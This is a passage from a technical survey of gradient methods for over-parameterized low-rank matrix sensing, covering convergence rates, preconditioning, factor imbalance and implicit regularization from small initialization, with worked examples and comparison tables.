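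Noise limits how much the slowdown matters, since there is no point in continuing once the error reaches the noise level. But more measurements lower that level. In the bound of Zhuo and colleagues, the number of steps needed to reach it grows like $\sqrt{m}$, so a hundred times as many measurements require ten times as many steps. When $r=r^*$, the number of steps grows only logarithmically in $m$.

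The matching lower bound comes from Xiong and colleagues. They start from a random factor of scale $\alpha$ and track $A$, the sum of the squared lengths of the rows of $U$ that should vanish. After an initial phase, each step satisfies

$$A^+\ge A\,(1-C\eta A)$$

for some constant $C$. This is a discrete version of $s'=-2s^2$, so $A$ cannot fall faster than $1/t$, nor the squared error faster than $1/t^2$.

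The theorem has a narrower scope than its usual one-line summary suggests. It covers full observation, not matrix sensing, and it requires a search rank of at least a constant times

$$\Bigl((r^*\kappa)^2\log\bigl(r^*\sqrt{\sigma_1(X^*)}/\alpha\bigr)\Bigr)^4.$$

For $r^*=2$, $\kappa=1$, $\sigma_1(X^*)=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this expression is about 850,000. At realistic search ranks, the evidence for the slow rate comes from exact small examples like the one above and from simulations, and the two agree.

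### Two factors of unequal size

A second factor can restore linear convergence without any change to the algorithm. With $X=UV^{\top}$, the loss in one redundant direction is $\tfrac12(uv)^2$, and gradient flow gives

$$u'=-uv^2,\qquad v'=-vu^2.$$

As before, $u^2$ and $v^2$ change at the same rate, so $c=u^2-v^2$ stays constant. If $c$ is positive, $u^2$ never falls below $c$, so $v$ shrinks at least as fast as $\exp(-ct)$. The product obeys $(uv)'=-(u^2+v^2)\,uv$, so it also decays exponentially. If $c=0$, the two factors stay equal and the equation is again $u'=-u^3$.

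Starting from $u=v=0.1$, gradient descent with step size $1/2$ again needs about 100 million steps to reduce the same redundant singular value, $uv=0.01$, to $10^{-8}$. Starting from $u=0.3$ and $v=1/30$, it needs about 300 steps, because $u$ stays large and only $v$ has to shrink towards zero.

Xiong and colleagues turn this into a theorem for noiseless matrix sensing. They draw the entries of both factors at random, but make the scale of $U$ three times that of $V$. The imbalance matrix $U^{\top}U-V^{\top}V$ then starts with all its eigenvalues of order $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of $U$, and small steps keep them there. For $r^*<r<n/8$, and after an initial phase, the squared error is at most a fixed multiple of

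$$\Bigl(1-\frac{\eta\alpha^2}{8}\Bigr)^{t/4}.$$

As a result, gradient descent on a symmetric problem converges linearly instead of sublinearly when two unbalanced factors replace the single one.

The rate depends on the starting scale, and the paper shows that this is unavoidable in the worst case. In a fully observed example with $r=r^*+1$, and with diagonal factors that start at $\alpha$ except for one redundant entry of $\alpha/3$, the squared error never falls below

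$$\frac{\alpha^4}{36}(1-4\eta\alpha^2)^{2t}.$$

The guaranteed rate for matrix sensing is far too slow to predict convergence in practice. The theorem limits the step size to a multiple of $\alpha^4$, where $\alpha$ is the starting scale, so halving the error bound takes at least on the order of $\alpha^{-6}$ steps. For $n=100$ and $r=4$, with the unspecified constants set to 1 and $\sigma_1(X^*)=1$, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about $2.4\times10^{-8}$, so halving the bound takes more than $10^{46}$ steps. In experiments, convergence was visibly linear, and faster for larger starting scales.

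The small starting scale matters because the imbalance stays at its initial level. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose increasing the imbalance once, when the iterates are close to a solution. They compute the singular value decomposition of $U$, rescale $U$ so that all its singular values equal a chosen number $\beta$, and apply the inverse rescaling to $V$, which leaves the product $UV^{\top}$ unchanged. In the scalar example, this replaces $u=v=0.1 $ with, for example, $u=0.5$ and $v=0.02$, after which about 100 ordinary steps are enough.

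After the rescaling, each step multiplies the bound on the squared error by $(1-\eta\beta^2/2)^2$. This factor does not depend on $\alpha$, but it does depend on $\kappa$ through the limits on $\beta$ and $\eta$. If $\sigma_1(X^*)=1$, the theorem allows $\beta$ up to a multiple of $1/\kappa$ and $\eta$ up to a multiple of $\beta^2$, so the number of steps needed for a given accuracy can grow like $\kappa^4$.

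### What a balancing penalty does to the rate

If imbalance is what makes the redundant directions converge quickly, a balancing penalty of the kind that Tu and colleagues used should slow them down again. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, study the penalty $\tfrac18\lVert U^{\top}U-V^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$. In one redundant direction the total loss becomes

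$$\tfrac12(uv)^2+\tfrac18(u^2-v^2)^2=\tfrac18(u^2+v^2)^2.$$

This is quartic in every direction. Under gradient flow, $\rho=u^2+v^2$ satisfies $\rho'=-\rho^2$, so it decays like $1/t$, while the ratio of $u$ to $v$ stays constant. Starting from $u=0.3$ and $v=1/30$, the product $uv$ takes about 22 million steps to reach $10^{-8}$, compared with about 300 without the penalty.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers noisy matrix sensing from a start close to a balanced solution. For step sizes up to a multiple of $1/\sigma_1(X^*)$, the spectral error after $t$ steps is at most a constant times

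$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{\eta t+1/\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)},\ \kappa\,\sigma_\xi\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{m}}\right\},$$

where $\sigma_\xi$ is the scale of the noise in each measurement and the measurement matrices have entries of typical size 1. The number of measurements must be at least of order $\kappa^2(n_1+n_2)\,r^2$, and more if the noise is large compared with $\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)$. At $r=r^*$ the first term improves to linear convergence.

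They also give a fully observed 2 × 2 example in which the error $e_t$ lies between $1/(1/e_0+6\eta t)$ and $1/(1/e_0+2\eta t)$, so no analysis can improve the $1/t$ rate in general. The factors start equal in this example, so the penalty stays zero and descent would be just as slow without it. The scalar calculation above shows that the penalty also slows descent when the factors are unequal.

The two theorems are hard to compare directly. Xiong and colleagues guarantee a linear rate for noiseless data, but with very small steps from a very small initialisation, whereas Chen and colleagues allow noise and ordinary step sizes. If noise keeps the error above one per cent anyway, a $1/t$ rate may be adequate.

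### Preconditioning

Preconditioning attacks the cause of the slowdown directly by undoing the multiplication of the gradient by $X$. For a symmetric problem with one factor, each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary factor gradient $\nabla f(X)\,U$.
2. Form the $r\times r$ matrix $U^{\top}U$ and add a damping parameter $\lambda\ge0$ to its diagonal.
3. Multiply the gradient on the right by the inverse of this small matrix.
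4. Move $U$ by $-\eta$ times the result.

The complete update is

$$U^+=U-\eta\,\nabla f(X)\,U\,(U^{\top}U+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

To first order, the preconditioned step changes $X$ by $-\eta(\nabla f(X)P+P\,\nabla f(X))$, where $P=U(U^{\top}U+\lambda I)^{-1}U^{\top}$. In a direction where $X$ has singular value $s$, the weight on the gradient is now $s/(s+\lambda)$ instead of $s$. This weight is close to 1 for every $s$ much larger than $\lambda$, which removes the dependence on $\kappa$ in the signal directions. Newton's method would achieve something similar, but it uses an $nr\times nr$ matrix, whereas the additional work here is of order $nr^2+r^3$.

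With $\lambda=0$, the method is scaled gradient descent (ScaledGD), which Tong, Ma and Chi introduced for $r=r^*$. From a good starting point, it converges linearly at a rate independent of $\kappa$. When $r>r^*$, however, $U^{\top}U$ becomes nearly singular as $U$ approaches the solution, and its inverse can magnify small errors.

To see how, suppose that errors elsewhere in the matrix contribute an amount $h$ to the gradient in the redundant direction, as happens with incomplete measurements. The redundant entry of $U$ then changes to

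$$x^+=x-\eta\,\frac{(s+h)\,x}{s+\lambda},\qquad s=x^2.$$

Let $h=0.001$, $x=0.0001$ and $\eta=1/2$. With $\lambda=0$, the step sends $x$ to about $-5$, so the redundant singular value grows from $10^{-8}$ to about 25. With $\lambda=0.01$, the step changes $x$ by about $5\times10^{-6}$.

Too much damping also slows convergence. If $\lambda$ stays fixed while $s$ shrinks, the weight $s/(s+\lambda)$ tends to zero and the $1/t$ rate returns. Without contamination, reducing $s$ from 0.01 to $10^{-8}$ takes about 10 million steps with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, but about 25 with $\lambda=s$ at every step.

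### Damping that shrinks with the error

PrecGD, by Zhang and colleagues, reduces $\lambda$ at the same pace as the error. Their proof requires $\lambda$ to lie between two constant multiples of $\lVert UU^{\top}-X^*\rVert_F$. The lower limit keeps the curvature along the preconditioned step bounded, so a fixed step size is safe. The upper limit keeps the gradient, measured in the geometry of the preconditioner, large compared with the loss.

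The true error is unknown, but when the data are noiseless, restricted isometry makes the norm of the residual $\mathcal A(UU^{\top})-y$ a good substitute. With this choice, PrecGD converges linearly for matrix sensing when it starts close to the solution, at a rate independent of $\kappa$.

In a test with 4 × 4 matrices of rank 2, plain gradient descent, ScaledGD and PrecGD all converged linearly when the search rank was 2, although plain gradient descent was slower. When the search rank was 4, plain gradient descent became sublinear, ScaledGD behaved erratically, and only PrecGD still converged linearly.

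The theorem's convergence rate is independent of the condition number $\kappa$, but its constant worsens roughly like $1/\sqrt{r-r^*}$ when there are many redundant columns. The condition number still affects initialisation. Zhang and colleagues guarantee that spectral initialisation is good enough if the isometry constant $\delta$ is at most $1/(8\kappa\sqrt{r^*})$, which is about 0.009 for $\kappa=10$ and $r^*=2$. By the standard bound for Gaussian measurements, this requires about 3,200 times as many measurements as $\delta=1/2$.

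Noise makes $\lambda$ harder to choose, because the residual no longer tends to zero as the error does. Zhang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise variance from the mean squared residual before taking the square root. If $\lambda$ tracks the true error, the best iterate reaches a squared error of order $nr/m$ times the noise variance, up to a logarithmic factor. No method can do much better when $r$ is close to $r^*$.

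Preconditioning also helps with robust losses. For the sum of absolute residuals, a preconditioned subgradient method by Tong, Ma and Chi converges linearly from a good starting point when $r=r^*$, but this guarantee does not extend to $r>r^*$. Zhang and colleagues tested the over-parameterised case by raising the absolute residuals to the power 1.1, 1.4 or 1.7, on 10 × 10 matrices with true rank 2, search rank 4 and $\kappa=100$. The undamped method diverged, but the damped one converged linearly at all three powers, which no theorem yet explains.

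### Fixed damping from a small start

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Preconditioning in Overparameterized Low-Rank Matrix Sensing*, keep $\lambda$ fixed and avoid the slow phase in another way. Their method, ScaledGD($\lambda$), starts from a random factor so small that the redundant part is already below the target accuracy. The damping then only has to keep that part from growing while the signal grows to full size. (The next section explains why a small start favours the signal.)

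The damping parameter must be within a factor of 100 of a small constant times $\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)$. For an initialisation of scale $\alpha$ and a matrix of spectral norm 1, the Frobenius error falls to $\alpha^{1/3}$ after about $\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$ steps, up to a constant. The initialisation scale therefore determines the final accuracy when $r>r^*$. An error of $10^{-6}$ requires $\alpha=10^{-18}$, which is practical because the number of steps grows only logarithmically in $1/\alpha$. When $r=r^*$, the error converges to zero.

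In total, a relative accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of

$$\log\kappa\cdot\log(\kappa n)+\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

steps. Xu and colleagues compare this with the best bound they know for plain gradient descent from a small random start. Their condition number is that of the factor, the square root of $\kappa$. After conversion, the bound for gradient descent is of order $\kappa^4+\kappa^3\log(\kappa n/\varepsilon)$, which at $\kappa=100$ already exceeds 100 million. Both figures are upper bounds, so their ratio may exaggerate the real difference.

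Fixed damping has another advantage at high search ranks. PrecGD's theorem uses an isometry constant at rank $2r$, so the guarantee requires more measurements as the search rank grows. ScaledGD($\lambda$) needs restricted isometry only at rank $r^*+1$, and the number of Gaussian measurements grows like $nr^{*2}$ at any search rank, even $r=n$. Its error from noise is also independent of $r$. But the isometry constant must be below a multiple of $1/\sqrt{r^*}$ divided by an unspecified power of $\kappa$. Users also have to guess the size of $\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)$, which is hard when they do not know $r^*$.

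### Updating the factors in turn

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, remove the damping altogether. They use two factors and update one at a time:

$$U^+=U-\eta\,\nabla f(UV^{\top})\,V\,(V^{\top}V)^{\dagger},\qquad V^+=V-\eta\,\nabla f(U^+V^{\top})^{\top}U^+\,(U^{+\top}U^+)^{\dagger}.$$

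The symbol $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero singular values and leaves the zeros alone.

With $V$ fixed, the matrix $UV^{\top}$ depends linearly on $U$, so the loss is quadratic and has none of the higher-order terms that damping had to control. The first half-step changes the matrix by

$$-\eta\,\nabla f(X)\,V(V^{\top}V)^{\dagger}V^{\top}.$$

The matrix product to the right of the gradient is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $V$. It depends on the directions of $V$'s columns but not their lengths, so a nearly vanished column cannot cause a huge step. In the scalar example, each half-step multiplies the product of the two factors by $1-\eta$. At $\eta=1/2$, a full iteration divides that product by four, and ten iterations take it from 0.01 to below $10^{-8}$.

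Liu and colleagues state a much stronger theorem, which gives linear convergence down to the noise level from any random start, for every step size below $1/(1+\delta_{r+r^*})$, provided only that $\delta_{r+r^*}<1$. The proof does not establish this, because it relies on a lemma that the preconditioned gradient with respect to either factor is large whenever the loss is large. The lemma fails when every entry is observed, $U=0$ and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular to the rows of $X^*$, since both factor gradients are then zero but the loss is still positive.

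The proof wrongly bounds the part of the gradient in the column space of $V$ by the size of the whole gradient. Its conclusion also conflicts with known counterexamples for isometry constants below 1. The factored gradient is zero at a spurious local minimum, so no preconditioner can move the iterates away from it.

The experiments support the idea that the method could still work well from random starts with good measurements. On 20 × 20 matrices with true rank 5, search rank 10 and $\kappa=100$, the alternating method converged faster than a damped method for noisy data, even though the damped method started from a spectral initialisation. Plain gradient descent from a tiny start took nearly 100 times as many iterations but reached a smaller final error. However, these tests used 1,000 measurements of matrices with only 400 entries, so they provide little evidence about the case where there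 are fewer measurements than entries and recovery depends on low rank.

### Keeping one factor orthonormal

Direction–magnitude decomposition prevents the factor from shrinking in the first place. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Direction–Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization*, write a symmetric matrix as

$$X=Q\Theta Q^{\top},$$

where $Q$ has $r$ orthonormal columns and $\Theta$ is a symmetric $r\times r$ matrix. The columns of $Q$ hold the directions, and $\Theta$ holds the magnitudes. A redundant direction now disappears when the corresponding entry of $\Theta$ becomes zero. That entry enters $X$ linearly, so the loss is quadratic in it, and gradient descent on $\Theta$ converges linearly.

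The two parts have separate updates. For $Q$, the method ignores $\Theta$ and takes a gradient step on $\tfrac14\lVert QQ^{\top}-X^*\rVert_F^2$, the objective of principal component analysis, then restores orthonormal columns. For $\Theta$, it takes a gradient step of size $\mu_\Theta$ on the original loss:

$$\Theta^+=\Bigl(1-\frac{\mu_\Theta}2\Bigr)\Theta+\frac{\mu_\Theta}2\,Q^{\top}X^*Q.$$

At $\mu_\Theta=2$, the value in the theorem, this sets $\Theta$ to the best choice for the current $Q$ in one step.

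All the difficulty is then in finding the directions, and here a larger search rank helps. The column space of $Q$ only has to contain that of $X^*$. A random subspace of dimension $r$ overlaps more with any given direction as $r$ grows, and at $r=n$ it contains everything from the start. From a random $Q$, and for $r^*\le n/2$, Wei and colleagues prove that the loss falls below $\varepsilon$ within a number of steps of order

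$$\kappa^2\bigl(q^2+q\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr),\qquad q=\frac{n\,r\,r^*}{(r-r^*)^2}.$$

For $n=100$ and $r^*=2$, $q$ is 600 at search rank 3, about 31 at rank 10 and about 4 at rank 50. Each step takes longer at a higher search rank, but the bound on the number of steps falls much faster than the time per step rises, at least at first.

Wei and colleagues also describe a variant that needs no spare rank. It extracts one eigenvector and eigenvalue at a time, with $r=1$, until none are left. If the eigenvalues of $X^*$ are well separated, the number of steps grows like $\kappa$ instead of $\kappa^2$, and each step uses less memory.

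Both theorems cover only full observation, where $X^*$ is already known and the task amounts to computing its eigenvectors, which standard routines can do. For matrix sensing and matrix completion, the evidence for direction–magnitude decomposition is experimental. A related method, which also keeps one factor orthonormal, does have a theorem for over-parameterised sensing. It uses a form of weight normalisation, a neural network technique that separates the length of a weight vector from its direction. Wei and colleagues credit 2025 work on this method with faster convergence rates for sensing, and there too the rate improves with the search rank.

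### The methods compared

Total work depends on the operations per step as well as the number of steps. Zhuo and colleagues estimate that factored gradient descent needs on the order of $mnr$ operations per step and projected gradient descent $mn^2$. By their count, the factored method reaches the noise level with less total work as long as $m$ is well below $n^3$, despite its sublinear rate. However, the $mnr$ estimate holds only for structured measurement matrices, such as rank-one matrices, and not for dense ones.

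In the table, "basic cost" means the cost of computing the residuals and multiplying the gradient by thin factors. The first six rows and the last row cover theorems for matrix sensing. The alternating method has only experimental support, and the theorem for direction–magnitude decomposition assumes full observation.

| Method | Rate when $r>r^*$ | Dependence on $\kappa$ | Cost per step | Start required |
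|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored, one factor | error of order $1/t$ | measurements grow like $\kappa^2$ | basic | close to the answer |
| Two unbalanced factors | linear, slower for small $\alpha$ | strict limits on $\delta$ and $\alpha$ | basic | tiny, random, unequal scales |
| Same, with one rescaling | linear | steps up to order $\kappa^4$ | basic, plus one decomposition in total | same |
| Two factors with balancing penalty | $1/t$ down to the noise level | measurements grow like $\kappa^2$ | basic, plus $r\times r$ products | close and nearly balanced |
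| PrecGD | linear | none in the rate; strict limit on $\delta$ for the start | basic, plus an $r\times r$ inverse | close to the answer |
| ScaledGD($\lambda$) | linear, to an accuracy set by $\alpha$ | logarithmic in steps; strict limit on $\delta$ | basic, plus an $r\times r$ inverse | tiny, random |
| Alternating preconditioning | linear in experiments | fast at $\kappa=100$ in experiments | two half-steps, each with an $r\times r$ inverse | moderate random start in experiments |
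| Direction–magnitude decomposition | linear, faster for larger $r$ | steps grow like $\kappa^2$ | basic, plus restoring orthonormal columns | random orthonormal $Q$ |
| Projected gradient descent | linear | none in the rate | full gradient and its leading $r$ singular vectors after the step | any, if $L/\mu<1+2\sqrt{r/r^*}$ and the step size is in Teng Zhang's interval |

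## Small initialisation: low rank without a projection

ScaledGD($\lambda$) works at any search rank because it starts from a tiny random factor. Plain factored gradient descent does too when started this way, although nothing in the method limits the rank. For example, $X^*$ could be a 100 × 100 positive semidefinite matrix of rank 2, with 1,000 Gaussian measurements and a square factor $U$, so that the search rank is 100. The product $UU^{\top}$ can be any positive semidefinite matrix, and infinitely many of these typically fit the data exactly. Every second-order critical point of the factored loss also fits the data at this search rank. The loss landscape therefore does not distinguish $X^*$ from the other matrices that fit, but gradient descent from a tiny start still finds $X^*$.

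### From a conjecture to a theorem

Gunasekar and colleagues drew attention to this behaviour in 2017. They conjectured that, as the starting scale shrinks to zero, gradient descent converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute with one another, which random ones do not.

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved the conjecture for matrix sensing under restricted isometry. Scale $X^*$ to spectral norm 1 and start from $\alpha$ times any orthogonal $n\times n$ matrix. If $\delta_{4r^*}$ is at most a constant times $1/(\kappa^3\sqrt{r^*}\log^2n)$, and $\alpha$ and the step size $\eta$ are small enough, then

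$$\lVert U_TU_T^{\top}-X^*\rVert_F^2\le C\,\frac{\alpha\sqrt n}{\kappa^2}$$

for every number of steps $T$ between about $\kappa\log(n/\alpha)/\eta$ and $1/(\eta\sqrt{n\kappa\alpha})$.

With $n=100$, $\kappa=1$ and all constants set to 1, starting at $\alpha=10^{-6}$ gives a Frobenius error of about 0.003 between steps $18/\eta$ and $100/\eta$. Starting at $\alpha=10^{-10}$ gives an error of about 0.00003 between steps $28/\eta$ and $10{,}000/\eta$. A smaller start improves the accuracy and makes the stopping time less critical, but takes a few more steps. Li and colleagues conclude that noiseless problems do not need early stopping if the start is small enough, and their simulations support this.

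### Early steps act like the power method

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi explained in 2021 how the small start selects the right directions. While $U$ is tiny, $UU^{\top}$ is negligible next to $X^*$, so the gradient hardly changes from one step to the next. With symmetric measurement matrices the update is

$$U^+=U-\eta\,\nabla f(UU^{\top})\,U\approx(I+\eta M)\,U,\qquad M=\sum_{i=1}^m y_iA_i.$$

After $t$ steps, $U_t\approx(I+\eta M)^tU_0$. This is the power method, which finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix by multiplying by it repeatedly. A small random start therefore lets gradient descent find the leading eigenvectors of $M$ itself, whereas spectral initialisation computes them in a separate step before the descent begins.

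Restricted isometry at rank $r^*+1$ keeps $M$ within $\delta\lVert X^*\rVert_F$ of $X^*$ in spectral norm. So $r^*$ eigenvalues of $M$ are close to the nonzero eigenvalues of $X^*$, and the others have size at most $\delta\lVert X^*\rVert_F$. The component of $U$ along each eigenvector of $M$ grows exponentially at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue.

Suppose $X^*=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and incomplete measurements give $M$ the eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. The signal and redundant entries of $U$ both start at $\alpha$. With $\eta=0.1$, the signal entry grows by 10 per cent per step and the redundant entry by 1 per cent. The table ignores the slowdown as the signal approaches full size.

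| Starting scale $\alpha$ | Steps until the signal entry reaches 1 | Redundant entry at that time | Redundant singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | 72 | 0.0021 | $4.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 145 | $4.2\times10^{-6}$ | $1.8\times10^{-11}$ |

The redundant entry ends at about $\alpha^{0.9}$, so the error shrinks as a power of $\alpha$ while the number of steps grows only like $\log(1/\alpha)$. In a noiseless problem, the residual is close to zero once the signal reaches full size. The residual drove the redundant entry's growth, so the entry then stops growing and begins the slow decay described in the previous section.

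The factor is essential here. Gradient descent on the full matrix $X$ adds $\eta M$ to $X$ at the first step instead of multiplying by $I+\eta M$, so the two components begin in the ratio 10 to 1, and a smaller initialisation cannot improve that ratio. If descent on $X$ starts from zero, it converges to the matrix of smallest Frobenius norm that fits the measurements, which is the projection of $X^*$ onto the span of the measurement matrices. With 1,000 Gaussian measurements of a 100 × 100 matrix, this projection retains about a tenth of the squared norm of $X^*$, so the relative error is about 95 per cent. Li and colleagues also tried descent on $X$ with a projection that removes negative eigenvalues, and it recovered the matrix less well than factored descent.

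### One component at a time

When the nonzero singular values of $X^*$ differ, the corresponding components reach full size at different times. Suppose the singular values are 10, 5 and 1, every entry is observed, and $\alpha=10^{-6}$. Under gradient flow, a component with singular value $\sigma$ reaches full size at a time of about $\log(\sqrt\sigma/\alpha)/\sigma$, which is 1.5, 2.9 and 13.8 for the three components. Between times 1.5 and 2.9, the iterate is close to the best rank-one approximation of $X^*$. From then until time 13.8, it is close to the best rank-two approximation, and afterwards it is close to $X^*$.

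At each of these plateaus the iterate is near a strict saddle, where the gradient is almost zero but the next component is still growing. Jin and colleagues proved in 2023 that gradient descent for over-parameterised matrix sensing learns matrices of increasing rank in this way. Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, cite Jin and colleagues' result that gradient descent encounters at most $r^*$ saddles before reaching the solution. The example has three, at ranks 0, 1 and 2. Components with equal singular values grow together, so the rank can jump by more than one.

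The order of learning matters for the proofs. Li and colleagues show that the iterates stay close to matrices of rank at most $r^*$ throughout. On such matrices the measured loss behaves almost like the loss with every entry observed, so gradient descent on incomplete data follows the path it would take on complete data.

### Why low-rank isometry is enough

The landscape theorems need restricted isometry at rank $r+r^*$. In the opening example, where the search rank is 100, this would mean isometry over all 100 × 100 matrices, which is impossible with only 1,000 measurements. Gradient descent from a small initialisation needs restricted isometry only at about twice the true rank.

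The reason lies in how far the gradient can deviate from the error $E=UU^{\top}-X^*$. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery*, use two bounds that go back to Stöger and Soltanolkotabi:

$$\lVert\nabla f(UU^{\top})-E\rVert\le\delta\lVert E\rVert_F\ \text{ if }E\text{ has low rank},\qquad \lVert\nabla f(UU^{\top})-E\rVert\le\delta\lVert E\rVert_*\ \text{ always}.$$

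The second bound follows from splitting $E$ into rank-one matrices and applying restricted isometry to each. It is weak for a large matrix of high rank, but the redundant part of $U$ is tiny. If that part contributes 98 singular values of $1.8\times10^{-11}$, their sum is below $2\times10^{-9}$, and so is their effect on the gradient. The signal part of the error has rank at most $2r^*$, so the first bound covers it.

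Zhuo and colleagues, whose descent started near the answer, split the rows of $U$ into signal and redundant parts according to the column space of $X^*$. This does not work well from a small random start, because the leading eigenvectors of $M$ are slightly tilted away from that column space. The growing columns then carry a component outside it that grows with them. Ding and colleagues instead split the columns, following the proof of Stöger and Soltanolkotabi. The signal consists of the combinations of columns that overlap with $X^*$, including their tilt, and the perpendicular combinations form the part that has to stay small.

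### Two factors that balance themselves

A rectangular matrix needs two factors, and a small start tends to equalise them. While both are tiny, a signal component with singular value $\sigma$ follows

$$u^+=u+\eta\sigma v,\qquad v^+=v+\eta\sigma u.$$

The sum $u+v$ grows by a factor $1+\eta\sigma$ per step, while the difference $u-v$ shrinks by a factor $1-\eta\sigma$. Even if one factor starts at zero, both soon have almost the same size.

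The balance is less exact when measurements are incomplete. *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie, 2023) tracks the imbalance matrix $U^{\top}U-V^{\top}V$ in simulations. With every entry observed, the imbalance stayed almost constant. In matrix sensing, it grew at first and then settled at a value orders of magnitude larger, though still small. It was much smaller in the redundant directions than overall. The proof has to control these directions separately, because a bound on the whole imbalance would require much smaller step sizes.

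The theorem covers every search rank $r\ge r^*$. If $X^*$ has spectral norm 1 and $\delta_{2r^*+1}$ is at most a constant times $1/(\kappa^3\sqrt{r^*})$, gradient descent from random factors of scale $\alpha$ reaches a spectral error of order $\alpha^{3/5}$ without a balancing penalty. The number of steps is of order $\log(1/\alpha)/(\eta\,\sigma_{r^*}(X^*))$, ignoring the logarithm's dependence on the matrix size and search rank.

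The result was also new for $r=r^*$. Landscape theorems do not bound the running time, and Soltanolkotabi and colleagues know of no earlier polynomial bound for rectangular sensing that allows a random start and assumes only restricted isometry.

### Perturbations small enough to keep the rank low

The standard remedy for slow escape from saddle points is perturbed gradient descent, which adds a random perturbation whenever the gradient becomes small. In an over-parameterised model, these perturbations harm recovery. Ma, Liang and Fattahi ran the method on a 20 × 20 matrix of true rank 3. With search rank 3, it converged linearly to the true matrix, but with search rank 4, it ended at a matrix of higher rank with a substantial error.

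A perturbation moves the iterate in every direction. Part of it helps the iterate escape the saddle, and the rest enlarges the redundant columns. In the classical analysis, reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes perturbations of size about $\varepsilon$, and gradient descent may encounter up to about $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ saddles. The total size of the perturbations can then reach about $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, which is 10 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

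Ma and colleagues show that much smaller kicks also work. The distance from a saddle grows exponentially during escape, so the number of steps needed grows only as a power of $\log(1/\gamma)$ as the kick size $\gamma$ shrinks. In the two-rate example, the signal takes about 145 steps to grow from $10^{-6}$ to 1, and about 362 from $10^{-15}$.

Their framework applies to any smooth loss with an unknown low-dimensional region $\mathcal M$ that contains the desired answer. For matrix sensing, $\mathcal M$ consists of factors of rank at most $r^*$ whose size is bounded and whose columns are close to the column space of $X^*$. Each iterate splits into two parts,

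$$x=x^\sharp+x^\perp,$$

where the signal $x^\sharp$ is a nearest point of $\mathcal M$ and the residual $x^\perp$ is the rest. The algorithm does not compute this split, which serves only the analysis. The region must be closed under gradient steps, so that a point in $\mathcal M$ stays there. The rank condition holds automatically, because a gradient step multiplies $U$ from the left by a matrix and so cannot raise its rank.

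What remains is the growth of the residual, which depends on the curvature of the loss at $x^\sharp$ in the direction of $x^\perp$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the second derivative at $x^\sharp$, and let $c_i$ be the share of $\lVert x^\perp\rVert^2$ along the $i$-th eigenvector. The deviation rate is

$$d(x)=-\sum_{\lambda_i>0}c_i\lambda_i+3\sum_{\lambda_i<0}c_i|\lambda_i|,$$

and for step sizes up to $1/L$, where $L$ here bounds the curvature of the factored loss near $\mathcal M$, one step gives

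$$\lVert x^\perp_{t+1}\rVert\le\Bigl(1+\frac\eta2\,d(x_t)+\frac{\eta\rho}2\lVert x^\perp_t\rVert\Bigr)\lVert x^\perp_t\rVert.$$

The constant $\rho$ limits how fast the curvature changes. Positive curvature shrinks the residual and negative curvature makes it grow. The factor 3 comes from bounding $(1+\eta|\lambda|)^2$ by $1+3\eta|\lambda|$.

In the two-rate example, the redundant direction has curvature $-0.1$ at the start, so $d=0.3$. With $\eta=0.1$, the bound on growth is 1.5 per cent per step, and the actual growth is 1 per cent. Ma and colleagues found the same ratio in their experiments, where the logarithm of the residual's growth was close to $\eta/3$ times the sum of the deviation rates, compared with $\eta/2$ times that sum in the bound.

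If the deviation rate never exceeds about $1/(\eta T)$ over $T$ steps, the residual grows by at most a constant factor. For a general loss, $T$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so this condition is severe and may be impossible to prove. In matrix sensing, extra structure reduces $T$ to a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The deviation rate is also at most $45\,\sigma_1(X^*)\,r^*\kappa\delta$, so better measurements limit the residual's growth.

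The paper's own experiments on low-rank recovery used 20 × 20 matrices with singular values 10, 5 and 1 and the largest possible search rank, 20. The runs started at exactly zero, with added perturbations of size $10^{-15}$, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. The method recovered both symmetric and asymmetric matrices in sensing, in completion with 80 per cent of the entries observed, and in a model with binary measurements. On a sparse-vector problem, the residual grew about $10^5$-fold but started so small that it still ended below $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent on a computer makes rounding errors of about this size, so ordinary runs may already contain the necessary perturbations.

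### The price of a small start

The next table gives the number of Gaussian measurements that follows from each theorem's isometry condition, up to constants and logarithms.

| Result | Rank at which isometry must hold | Limit on $\delta$, up to constants and logarithms | Gaussian measurements | What limits the final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | $4r^*$ | $1/(\kappa^3\sqrt{r^*})$ | $\kappa^6r^{*2}n$ | starting scale |
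| Ding and colleagues | $2r^*$ | $1/(\kappa^2\sqrt{r^*})$ | $\kappa^4r^{*2}n$ | noise and starting scale |
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | $2r^*+1$ | $1/(\kappa^3\sqrt{r^*})$ | $\kappa^6r^{*2}(n_1+n_2)$ | starting scale |
| Ma and colleagues | $6r^*$ | $1/(\kappa^5r^{*2})$ | $\kappa^{10}r^{*5}n$ | size of the kicks |

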